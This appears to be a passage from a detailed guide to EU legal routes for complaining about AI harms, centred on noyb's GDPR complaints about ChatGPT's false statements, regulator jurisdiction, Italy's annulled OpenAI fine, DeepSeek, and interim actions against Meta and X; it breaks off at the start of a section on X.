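| Channel | Chatbot invents a crime by a named person | Image tool undresses someone in a photograph | Provider skips a required safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 77 and 80 | Yes, from the person named or a non-profit they authorise | Yes, from the person in the photograph or a non-profit they authorise | No |
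| DSA, Article 53 | Only if the chatbot is part of a service the DSA covers, and the complaint alleges a DSA breach | On the same conditions | No, though users can complain about a very large service's own risk assessment |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Probably not, because the Act has no general rule against false statements | Yes, from anyone, including a campaign group | No, because the tool excludes model duties |
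| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Only from a downstream provider, about a related breach of model duties | On the same conditions | Yes, but only from a downstream provider |
| Whistleblower tool | Only from an insider who suspects an AI Act breach | Yes, from an insider | Yes, from an insider |

The GDPR is the obvious choice for the invented crime. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, and none of them covers a false statement about someone. The closest is harmful manipulation, which hardly fits a chatbot that gets a criminal record wrong by chance. From December 2027, the AI Act will require high-risk systems such as recruitment software to be accurate. Until then, a job applicant whom such a tool falsely labels a thief also has to rely mainly on data protection law.

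The undressed photograph is the only fault for which two complaints make sense. The woman can ask a data protection authority to have her data deleted and expect to hear the result. She, or a campaign group, can also file a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act, arguing that the tool lacks adequate safeguards to protect people generally. That complaint goes to the AI Office or a national authority, depending on whose model the tool runs on. If the person who ordered the picture did so privately, she would have to report him to the police, because the AI Act does not apply to private users.

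A group gathering evidence for the Article 85 complaint could itself break the new ban, which also covers organisations that use a tool to make intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Every volunteer should therefore agree explicitly and in writing. Consent is no defence for images of children. The amended Act leaves room for testing by reference to national law, but a campaign group should not assume that this protects it.

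A campaign group that learns of the skipped evaluation cannot make a formal complaint under the AI Act, because the public tool does not cover the duty the company broke and only downstream providers can use Article 89(2). If the model runs inside a very large platform or search engine, the group could find a user willing to complain under the DSA that the service had not assessed its own systemic risks. The amended Act makes the DSA's risk assessment the starting point for examining AI systems in such services. But the complaint would concern a different breach, and a thorough assessment of ChatGPT as a search engine would not show that OpenAI had evaluated the model behind it.

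The group can still write to the AI Office, as the groups in the LinkedIn case wrote to the Commission. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the model duties, the Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about the article that requires evaluations, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Good evidence of a skipped evaluation would therefore reach officials already asking about the subject. The group would have no right to a reply, and might never learn whether anyone acted on its letter.

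## Writing a complaint about false statements by a chatbot

noyb has used the GDPR against OpenAI twice over false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority about a wrong date of birth, and in March 2025 it filed the Norwegian complaint about the invented murders. Neither case has reached a decision, so it is still unclear which of noyb's arguments a regulator will accept. The group drafted the two complaints quite differently, though, and anyone writing a new one can learn from both.

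To make a legal claim about a chatbot's wrong answer, complainants have to show that the answer contains false personal data about them. They also have to name the company that controls the data and explain how it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or correct the error.

### A wrong date of birth

Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the unnamed "public figure" in the Austrian complaint. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for him. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and to tell him what data it held on him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to change the date and disclosed nothing about the data it used, where that data came from or who received it.

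A wrong birthday does little harm, but it makes a convenient test case because a date of birth is a matter of fact that Schrems can prove with a passport.

noyb cited three GDPR rights: accuracy under Article 5(1)(d), rectification of inaccurate data under Article 16, and access to one's own data under Article 15. It asked the authority to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, to make the company answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

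The access claim has produced the only visible result so far. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement in May 2024 and that OpenAI replied to the access request a month later. noyb thought the reply was still incomplete. In July the authority sent a notice on settlement that gave noyb two weeks to challenge it, and noyb responded exactly two weeks later. A complainant who missed that notice might have lost the case after receiving only a partial answer.

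The case then moved to Ireland, where the regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a table of its AI cases, still listed it as pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it.

### An invented conviction

The Norwegian complainant has no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In the complaint, noyb pointed out that ChatGPT gave the correct home town and number of sons, and that the gap between the two ages was close to the real one. These details tie the story to him and not to somebody else with the same name. They also suggest that the model had learned something about him in training, although they could be correct guesses.

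noyb stated that nobody had ever accused the man of a crime, and that OpenAI had answered his own complaint with a template. It also quoted OpenAI's warning to users that output "may not always be accurate" and treated this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the GDPR. That goes too far, because Article 5(1)(d) requires every reasonable step and not perfect accuracy.

The legal argument is three short paragraphs long and relies only on Article 5(1)(d). Because noyb makes no access or rectification claim, it has only one breach to prove, but the man cannot use the case to find out what data OpenAI holds about him. The complaint might also have cited Article 10, which restricts the use of data about criminal convictions. It is an open question whether an invented conviction counts as such data, but raising it would have taken only a paragraph.

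noyb spent far more space on the choice of company, which takes up 12 of the complaint's 28 numbered paragraphs. It named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, and deliberately left out OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, because it wanted Norway's authority to decide the case. It argued that the Dublin office had opened only in September 2023, in a shared building, and that the 22 employees it could find on LinkedIn worked mostly in sales and customer support. The real decisions about the model therefore had to come from the United States. If the Irish company did share control, noyb added, the GDPR still allowed the man to complain about only one of the two.

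The argument did not keep the case in Norway. Ireland's regulator had taken the lead by the end of June 2025, and noyb has recorded no developments since. Complainants who do not mind which authority decides can name the controller given in the chatbot's privacy policy and leave out the two-page argument.

noyb asked for an order to delete the story and fine-tune the model, and for a temporary limit on the use of the man's data during the investigation. It only "suggested" a fine, since complainants have no right to one. It did not propose a deadline or a way to check whether the fine-tuning had worked. A complainant can propose both, because the GDPR lets an authority set the manner and period for compliance.

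Little indicates how the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, will rule. Its review of five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI told Schrems that it could not correct his date of birth. If OpenAI meant that engineers cannot find the date inside the model and edit it, that was largely right. A language model's knowledge is spread over a huge number of parameters, and adjusting them to fix one answer can make others worse.

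Article 16 of the GDPR has no exception for data that are technically hard to correct. Users see only the answer, which OpenAI can change without editing the model, for instance by instructing ChatGPT not to state a person's date of birth. A complaint should therefore ask for a correct output and let the company work out how to produce it. The Norwegian complaint asked for fine-tuning instead, which gave OpenAI the chance to argue about the method.

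OpenAI said it could block Schrems's name, but that would have hidden everything else about him too. This is a serious problem for a public figure, because people have good reasons to ask about his work, though it matters much less for the Norwegian man, since the public has no need to know about him. A name filter also misses questions that don't use the name, such as "who founded noyb?", and blocks answers about other people who share it. A company could instead run a second check on answers about certain people and remove only the disputed claims, but it would then have to keep a list of those people and the false things its chatbot had written about them.

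OpenAI's broadest defence was that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, replied that a system which cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Taken literally, this would stop chatbots from answering questions about any living person, including heads of government. The GDPR supports neither side fully. It has no exemption for products with unsolved faults, but it requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and what is reasonable depends on what is feasible. A check that was impractical in 2024 may be practical in 2026, so OpenAI's defence gets weaker as the technology improves. A complainant should describe what the company, or a competitor, already does to prevent the same error.

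OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the Norwegian complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search, which improved its accuracy. This change may persuade a regulator that no further order is necessary, but it does not settle whether OpenAI had taken every reasonable step when ChatGPT produced the murder story.

### What each fix changes

The possible remedies act on different parts of the product, and none of them rules out a new false story.

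| Measure | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the saved conversation | The stored copy of one answer | The model can write the story again |
| Block the name | What the chatbot shows when the name appears | Questions that avoid the name, and products without the filter |
| Add web search | The text the model works from | The search is off, finds nothing or finds a namesake |
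| Fine-tune the model | How the new version tends to answer | Other answers get worse, and older versions stay in use |
| Retrain without the person's data | What the model learned about the person | The model invents something about a name it does not know |

noyb's view that only retraining could make certain the false data were gone assumes that the murder story was in the model as data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an analysis from October 2026, disputes this: a hallucination is new content and not a copy of a mistake in the training data. If that is right, removing every true fact about the man would not stop ChatGPT from making up a crime, and it might leave the model with less to go on. What would help is training the model to answer that it does not know.

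Web search seems to have worked in his case. When Neowin repeated the question for *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT mentioned business owners with a similar name and noted that they might not be the same person. But he is no longer a typical private person, because a search for his name now finds international news coverage of the false story. Web search doesn't give the same protection to people with no online presence.

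### What the EDPB has decided

The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023 to coordinate the national investigations. Its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) gives the interim results and is the most useful document for an accuracy complaint. The taskforce accepted that ChatGPT's training method can lead to made-up outputs. The law firm William Fry notes that the taskforce also accepted that the purpose of the processing is to train the model, not to provide accurate information. This could help OpenAI, because accuracy under Article 5(1)(d) depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data.

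However, the taskforce found that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as fact, including those about people. OpenAI therefore has to inform them properly that the output is probabilistic and may be wrong. Such warnings help, but Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reports that the taskforce considered them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". OpenAI also has the burden of proving that its measures work.

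This answers the defence that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, but it is not a ruling. The Express Tribune's *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* explains that the findings were a "common denominator" among authorities whose own investigations were still open. The taskforce did not set an acceptable error rate or name a measure that would be enough. noyb did not cite the report, then ten months old, in the Norwegian complaint, but a new complaint should cite it.

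In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB dealt with the separate question of whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR's rights of correction and erasure may not apply to the model. Hamburg's data protection authority had concluded in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, so people's rights do not apply to the model itself, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

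The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects this as a general rule. A company can call its model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about individuals, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, by any means reasonably likely to be used. Authorities have to assess this case by case. The EDPB added that it may be possible to get inaccurate as well as accurate personal data out of a model, because the model infers them statistically. This helps someone in the Norwegian man's position, because it means a false statement is not automatically outside the GDPR.

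The opinion is less helpful on what a company must do about the error. None of the Irish regulator's four questions concerned accuracy, and IAPP counted 161 uses of "may" or "might" in the opinion. Complainants can avoid most of the dispute by basing their claim on the output, which they can show to the authority, and asking for changes to the model only as a further step. Hamburg's objection applies to the model, not to ChatGPT's output.

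Even a chatbot's output may not always count as personal data. Jansen argues that for hallucinations, this depends on whether they appear factual or fictional. A user who requests a crime story featuring his neighbour has probably not obtained a false statement of fact. The Norwegian man's evidence is about as strong as this kind gets, because he asked a plain question and the answer read like a news summary.

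### What evidence to keep

A chatbot's answer can change from one run to the next and after every update, so the complainant has to record it at the time. These items are worth saving:

- the exact prompt and the whole conversation before it, which shows that nobody asked for fiction
- the full answer, as a screenshot and as a link or exported file
- the date, the time and the country
- the product, the model name and version on display, and the type of account
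- the settings, above all web search, custom instructions and any memory of earlier chats
- the results of repeated runs, including those in which the answer was correct
- proof of the true facts, and all correspondence with the company

A company could suggest that ChatGPT got the man's home town from its memory of his earlier messages. The easiest way to rule this out is to have a friend ask the same question from a new account. Where the product allows it, running the test with search on and then off helps to show whether the model can answer correctly without searching.

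noyb gave the Norwegian authority a link to the conversation and the text of the answer, but it did not identify the model version or the settings, or report any repeated runs. That left room for OpenAI's reply about an older version. The EDPB's opinion suggests that companies let people report cases in which a model has memorised or repeated their data, together with the means to reproduce them, so that the company can test ways of making the model forget. The suggestion is voluntary and concerns memorised data, but a complaint that follows it is easier for an investigator to check.

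The complaint doesn't need to be long. Brennan (2026) reported in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that the Irish regulator wants people to "submit something short and to the point". The Norwegian complaint's seven pages are a reasonable upper limit, and the test records can go in an annex.

### One false answer or a measured rate

One false answer is enough for an individual claim. If ChatGPT calls a woman a thief in one of twenty attempts, it has still produced false data about her. Repeating the prompt matters more for the remedy than for proving the breach, because an authority will be less inclined to order a change if the statement no longer appears.

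A claim that a company's safeguards fail people in general needs more evidence. According to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb has pointed to other victims, including an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT linked to a bribery scandal and a German journalist whom it called a child abuser. These cases show that the Norwegian case was not unique, but not how common such errors are, since they came to light only because the people concerned noticed and protested. In the Austrian case, noyb also quoted a press report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. That range covers chatbots in general, does not measure false statements about people, and is far too old to describe the models of late 2026.

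A group could do its own test of how often a chatbot makes false statements about people. Suppose it recruits 200 volunteers who are not public figures, asks the chatbot ten times who each of them is, and has the volunteers mark the answers. If 30 of the 2,000 answers contain an invented crime, the rate is 1.5%. The group should settle the questions and the definition of a false answer before it starts, and report refusals separately. The rarer the error, the more runs the group will need.

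A campaign group usually needs an affected person for a GDPR complaint, and the test could also supply one, because any volunteer whom the chatbot falsely accuses is affected. The company may object that the group provoked the statement, but asking who somebody is hardly counts as provocation. The group can repeat the test whenever the company releases a new model. If the rate stays the same, the company can no longer answer that the complaint concerns an old version.

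## Which country's authority decides

Max Schrems complained about ChatGPT in Austria and the Norwegian man complained in Norway, but the Irish regulator now has both cases. This is because the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule sends a company's cross-border cases to a lead authority, the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The rule spares companies up to 30 parallel investigations, one for each country in the European Economic Area. It also limits the power of a complainant's home authority, although that authority can object to the lead authority's decision and, in an emergency, act alone.

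### From the local authority to the final decision

The local authority first checks whether the company's use of data is cross-border. This means that the company handles the data through establishments in several EU countries, or through one establishment in a way that substantially affects people in more than one country. Any popular chatbot from a company with an EU office meets this test. If the use is cross-border, the local authority passes the case to the lead authority but remains the complainant's point of contact.

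Article 56(2) of the GDPR makes an exception for cases that concern only an establishment in the local authority's country or substantially affect people only there. A false story about one private person might qualify, at least if the complaint asks only to have that story corrected. The local authority still has to inform the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case.

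The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the one that received the complaint. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and gives the others two weeks to respond. If it refuses, the dispute goes to the EDPB, where the national authorities vote. A decision needs a two-thirds majority within one month, or two months for a complex subject, after which a simple majority is enough. The lead authority then has one month to issue a final decision that follows the EDPB's.

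Objections can change a result considerably, as they did in the cases about Meta's advertising and WhatsApp. PPC Land (2026) lists Germany, France, Poland and Italy among the countries whose authorities objected to the Irish draft on WhatsApp.

Complainants have no vote, but they can write to their local authority early and explain which order they want. Writing early helps because four weeks is a short time for the authority to prepare a reasoned objection from scratch. Complainants who can choose between two authorities should prefer the one that objects more often to other authorities' drafts. If the authorities reject the complaint, the local authority issues the rejection, so the complainant can challenge it in a court at home.

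Article 66 lets any authority concerned skip the procedure when it sees an urgent need to protect people. It can then impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months, as Norway did against Meta in 2023. To make such measures last longer or apply elsewhere, it has to ask the EDPB.

### New deadlines from April 2027

The GDPR sets time limits for objections and votes but none for the lead authority's investigation, which takes most of the time. The EU adopted a procedural regulation, (EU) 2025/2518, in November 2025 to address this. It applies from 2 April 2027.

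Under the new rules, the lead authority normally has 15 months to produce its draft decision and can extend this by up to 12 months in complex cases. Cases that raise no serious disagreement can go through a simpler form of cooperation, which has a 12-month limit. Objections, a dispute before the EDPB and court appeals all take additional time.

Schrems's complaint was already in Ireland by January 2025. If the time limits had applied from then, a draft decision would have been due in April 2026, or in April 2027 if the regulator had treated the case as complex. The regulation is aimed at new cases, so noyb's two complaints about ChatGPT will probably finish under the old rules.

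The other changes affect what complainants can see and say:

- All authorities will ask for the same information before they accept a complaint, so one that is admissible in Vienna will also be admissible in Dublin.
- The lead authority has to send the others a summary of the main issues early on, which gives them a chance to disagree before it has written a draft.
- Complainants can comment on preliminary findings before the authorities decide.
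- An authority can close a case early if the company has put the problem right and the complainant does not object.

Early closure is convenient for a complainant who only wants their own data corrected, but one who wants a rule for all users should object, because the company could otherwise end the case by fixing one answer.

In April 2025, during negotiations over the regulation, critics predicted that it would create about ten types of procedure and delay cases further, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Its fixed deadlines should at least make delays easier to prove in court.

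### How Italy came to fine OpenAI

The one-stop-shop applies only to companies with an establishment in the EU. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the company had no EU establishment, so every national authority could investigate OpenAI independently. Italy's Garante was the only one to reach a final decision.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT with no EU establishment |
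| 20 March 2023 | A bug shows some users the titles of other people's chats |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI sets up an Irish company |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues an emergency order against ChatGPT |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaching the GDPR |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland's regulator recognises the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment and becomes lead authority |
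| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a six-month information campaign in Italian media |
| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the fine on condition that OpenAI provides a guarantee for the full sum |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls the decision |
| 28 May 2026 | The court's reasons become public |

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali opened this case on its own initiative, without a complaint, after press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine. It then examined the whole launch. It found that OpenAI had not reported the leak to it, had not settled on a legal basis for training its models before the launch, had informed people poorly about the use of their data, had not checked users' ages and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered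 in 2023.

### Finished and continuing breaches

By the time of the fine, Ireland had been the lead authority for more than eight months. The Garante accepted this but argued that it could still punish any breach that had ended before 15 February 2024. It said only breaches that OpenAI was continuing or repeating had to go to Ireland.

OpenAI's failure to report a data leak to the Garante is the clearest example of a finished breach. The leak exposed the data of 440 users in Italy. OpenAI reported it within the required 72 hours, but only to the Irish regulator. The Garante held that OpenAI should have told every authority whose residents were affected, because it had no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. On this view, the breach was complete on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI's Irish company existed.

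The training data was harder to classify. The Garante treated OpenAI's failure to document a legal basis before the launch as a finished violation and punished it. It left Ireland's authority to decide whether "legitimate interests" could justify the training at all, because OpenAI was still relying on that ground.

The original accusations also covered false statements about people. These were not among the breaches the Garante finally punished, so it presumably sent them to Dublin with the other matters. Its fine would therefore probably have done little to help people in the Norwegian man's position, even if it had remained in force.

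### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) examined only the first, which was that the Garante had no power to decide. The court therefore did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company sets up in the EU halfway through a case. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion is not binding, but the judge treated it as an authoritative guide. The judge found that the Garante had opened its proceedings lawfully in January 2024 but should have handed them over in February.

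The Garante relied on the same opinion, in which the EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing or repeated breaches. The Garante concluded that the opinion did not cover finished breaches. The judge took "mainly" to mean that the questions arise more often with long-running breaches, which are more likely to overlap with a company's move. But the judge reasoned that a case about a finished breach can also still be open when the company moves.

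The judge also had practical objections to the Garante's distinction. It is often unclear whether a breach has ended, so companies and authorities would not know which authority was in charge. A court would have to examine the breach before it could decide whether the authority had the power to examine it. A single case could also be split between several authorities, as this one had been.

The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a breach should apply. The judge replied that the law had not changed since the breach, but the facts had, because OpenAI had acquired an EU establishment. Other authorities had sent their files on ChatGPT to Ireland after February 2024, which the judge took as confirmation. None of the exceptions applied, because the case was not purely Italian, the Garante had not issued the fine as an urgent measure, and Ireland had not declined to handle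 the matter.

The objection to splitting cases is persuasive, and the Garante's treatment of the training data illustrates it well. The objection applies less to the leak, because it doesn't take a long inquiry to establish that a 72-hour deadline passed in March 2023.

### Can anyone still punish the launch?

The most serious criticism of the judgment concerns what happens to those finished breaches. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, point out that the court explained why Italy had lost its power to act but never showed how Ireland could have gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot act on breaches that ended before OpenAI was established there, nobody can, which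 Christakis and Monga call "an enforcement vacuum".

They also accuse the court of rejecting the distinction between finished and continuing breaches without examining it. That is too harsh, since the judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction. However, the judgment does not consider what would happen to each breach in Dublin.

In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm instead expects the Irish regulator to take up the accusations, so that the file "merely changes hands". The EDPB's opinion supports this reading, because the Board wrote that a transferred case continues before the new lead authority. Continuing the case would make little sense if the new authority could not judge anything that happened before the company arrived.

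The law firm's reading is probably better for most of the accusations. But the opinion is not binding and the EDPB wrote it mainly with continuing breaches in mind, so OpenAI could fight an Irish fine for the unreported leak on the ground that Christakis and Monga describe. They think the question should go to the EU's Court of Justice. It will get there only if a national court refers it, and no Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch appears to be public.

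They also worry that companies could copy the sequence. A foreign provider could launch without an EU office, wait for national authorities to build their cases, and then open an office in the country whose regulator it prefers. Every unfinished case would move there. PPC Land calls this a playbook for non-EU providers, and notes that OpenAI set up its Irish company four days after the leak. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and companies have ordinary reasons to open a Dublin office. Registering a company is also not enough, because the establishment has to carry out real activity through stable arrangements. OpenAI needed almost eleven months from registration to recognition, and a national authority that moves quickly can finish its case in that time.

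The annulment is probably final, unless the Garante appealed without announcing it. In June the Garante could still have appealed to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, but no appeal appears to have become public by early December 2026. Italian procedure normally allows six months from the publication of a judgment, plus a pause in August, and the judge signed this one on 23 March. Even if final, the ruling comes from a single first-instance judge and does not bind courts in other countries.

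The date of a company's EU establishment therefore matters as much to a complainant as the date of the breach. If a company has no EU office, it makes sense to press the local authority for an order that takes effect at once, because a fine issued years later may come too late. The annulment did not undo the changes OpenAI had made to ChatGPT after Italy's emergency order.

### DeepSeek and companies without an EU establishment

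Like OpenAI before February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. Christakis and Monga reported in June 2026 that about a dozen European authorities were investigating it in parallel. An authority that receives a complaint about DeepSeek can investigate and decide it without asking the Irish authority or any other.

Italy acted first, at the end of January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide. The Garante ordered the companies behind it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. They had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. This was a weak defence, because the GDPR applies to companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU, and the Garante blocked the service within days. The ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border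 Data Forum, which considers DeepSeek effectively excluded from the Italian market.

The order covered only Italy. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or comply with the rules on sending data to China. When the company did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content under the DSA. An authority that cannot easily enforce the rules against a company directly can sometimes act through the firms that distribute its product.

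A complaint about DeepSeek can therefore produce a quick result in one country, but people in other countries need their own authority to act, and any fine would be as hard to collect as those imposed on Clearview AI. The Italian ban also did not require DeepSeek's model to answer any differently.

Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to show how far the Rome judgment could reach. If the company opened a recognised EU office a month before one of the dozen authorities issued a fine, all of them would lose jurisdiction over their cases. The authority in Ireland, or whichever country DeepSeek chose, would then have to start from a dozen files in different languages, and it would be unclear whether it could punish the earlier conduct.

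A company without an EU establishment normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, whom authorities and users can contact. Appointing one does not give the company a lead authority. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the US company behind the chatbot Character.AI, €158,000. Its reasons included gaps in the privacy information and in the protection of minors, and the late appointment of a representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026). The Garante has evidently continued to pursue AI companies from outside the EU despite the Rome judgment, though this fine is about a hundredth of the one on OpenAI.

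### The ChatGPT Taskforce

When the EDPB set up its ChatGPT Taskforce in April 2023, many authorities were investigating OpenAI and none was in charge. Italy had issued its emergency order. Poland had a complaint from the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented details of his life, and France had at least five complaints. The Spanish authority and several German ones had also opened cases.

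The authorities used the taskforce to exchange information about their dealings with OpenAI, identify issues that needed a common approach and draft a shared questionnaire for the company. This probably saved work for both the authorities and OpenAI, which had told the Garante that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and was answering many regulators at once. The taskforce's May 2024 report gave complainants common positions to cite, including the one on accuracy.

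But the taskforce could only compare views, and each authority had to finish its own case. The EDPB can settle a dispute between a lead authority and its colleagues by a binding vote, but the taskforce had no such power. By March 2026, no authority except Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. According to the same source, an official from another country announced shortly after the Italian fine that their own decision was ready and would appear "imminently", but it had still not been published.

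The taskforce's report came out three months after Ireland became the lead authority. According to a footnote, pending cases about continuing breaches should move there, and the Rome judgment confirms that several authorities had sent their files. The Cross-Border Data Forum believes that the investigations and the taskforce helped push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe, the change that took these cases away from the other authorities.

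In February 2025, shortly after the Italian ban on DeepSeek, the EDPB extended the taskforce's work to AI enforcement in general and planned a quick response team for urgent matters. This cooperation is more useful against DeepSeek than it was against OpenAI after February 2024, because no lead authority is about to take over the DeepSeek cases. The taskforce still has no power to make decisions, so each authority investigating DeepSeek must reach its own decision.

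## Getting a company to change before any ruling

Since 2023, data protection authorities have taken days or weeks to get OpenAI, Meta and X to change how they use people's data. By contrast, Max Schrems's complaint about his date of birth has waited more than two and a half years for a decision. The authorities were quick because they acted before establishing whether the companies had broken the law.

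### Interim orders, court applications and commitments

The GDPR lets an authority order a company to temporarily limit or stop its use of personal data while an investigation is still open (an interim measure). In Ireland, Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also lets the Data Protection Commission (DPC) ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of data when the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people. More often, the authority negotiates and the company makes a commitment, knowing that an order or a court case could follow.

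To get an interim measure, an authority has to show an urgent risk, which takes far less evidence than proving a breach. An interim measure also puts more immediate pressure on the company than a fine under appeal, because an order to stop using data can close a service or delay a launch the same week.

Only an authority can use these powers. A complainant can ask for an interim measure, as noyb did for the Norwegian man, but has no right to one.

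### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, ten days after the ChatGPT data leak, the president of Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without that data, so the order in effect shut the service there until the company satisfied the regulator.

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists the nine conditions that the Garante set on 11 April for lifting the order. Two concerned the privacy policy. It had to explain how OpenAI trained its models on people's data, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT, and new users had to be able to read it before signing up. OpenAI also had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. Three more conditions required it to give people working ways to restrict the use of their data and to have it corrected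 or erased. Another two required an age gate for Italian users and a plan for keeping out children under 13. The last required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media and agree the content with the Garante in advance.

On 28 April, 29 days after the order, OpenAI told the Garante that it had complied. In those weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. It later worked with the company Yoti on a stricter check using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

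OpenAI ran the information campaign without the Garante's agreement, and the regulator thought it too short and too limited to reach the public. This became one of the grounds for the later fine.

None of the nine conditions specified what ChatGPT must or must not say. The right to correction came closest, since it let people report false statements about themselves. Chiara confirms that the Garante sent its file on false statements to Ireland as a continuing breach.

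### Meta's pause in AI training

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users across the European Economic Area. Users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*.

On 6 June noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries and asked them to stop Meta's change before it took effect. According to SpaceDaily, noyb argued that Meta planned to use all the data it had collected since 2007, public or not. That is much more than Meta had described to the DPC. Meta paused the training on 14 June.

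*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (Data Protection Commission, 2024) attributes Meta's pause on AI training in Europe to the regulator's own "intensive engagement" and does not mention noyb. Meta's account supports the regulator. In Irish Legal News' *Meta delays AI training roll-out in Europe following Irish regulator intervention*, the company says it had already incorporated the DPC's feedback when the DPC asked it to delay. Hamburg's data protection authority backed the request, and the UK regulator had its own demands, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash*.

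The DPC's request was therefore the immediate cause. But Meta and the DPC had been in contact for about three months, and the plan was still set for 26 June when noyb complained. The complaints put a formal request before 11 authorities, any of which could have tried to use the emergency power Norway had used against Meta a year earlier. They probably explain at least some of the timing.

During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the DPC asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models so that it could negotiate from a position all the authorities shared. Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. It also had to report to the DPC that October on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025).

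The Cross-Border Data Forum overstates the change when it says these conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original proposal. Meta still trained on adults' public posts, and people who disliked this still had to take the trouble to object. Opponents then turned to the civil courts.

Such pressure can also leave Europeans without a product. LegalTechTalk's *X suspends data processing for AI model after legal complaint* mentions that in July 2024, a month after the pause, Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU.

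### X's posts and the Irish High Court

On 7 May 2024, X (formerly Twitter) began using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The opt-out setting appeared only on 16 July, and some users got it even later, according to CPO Magazine.

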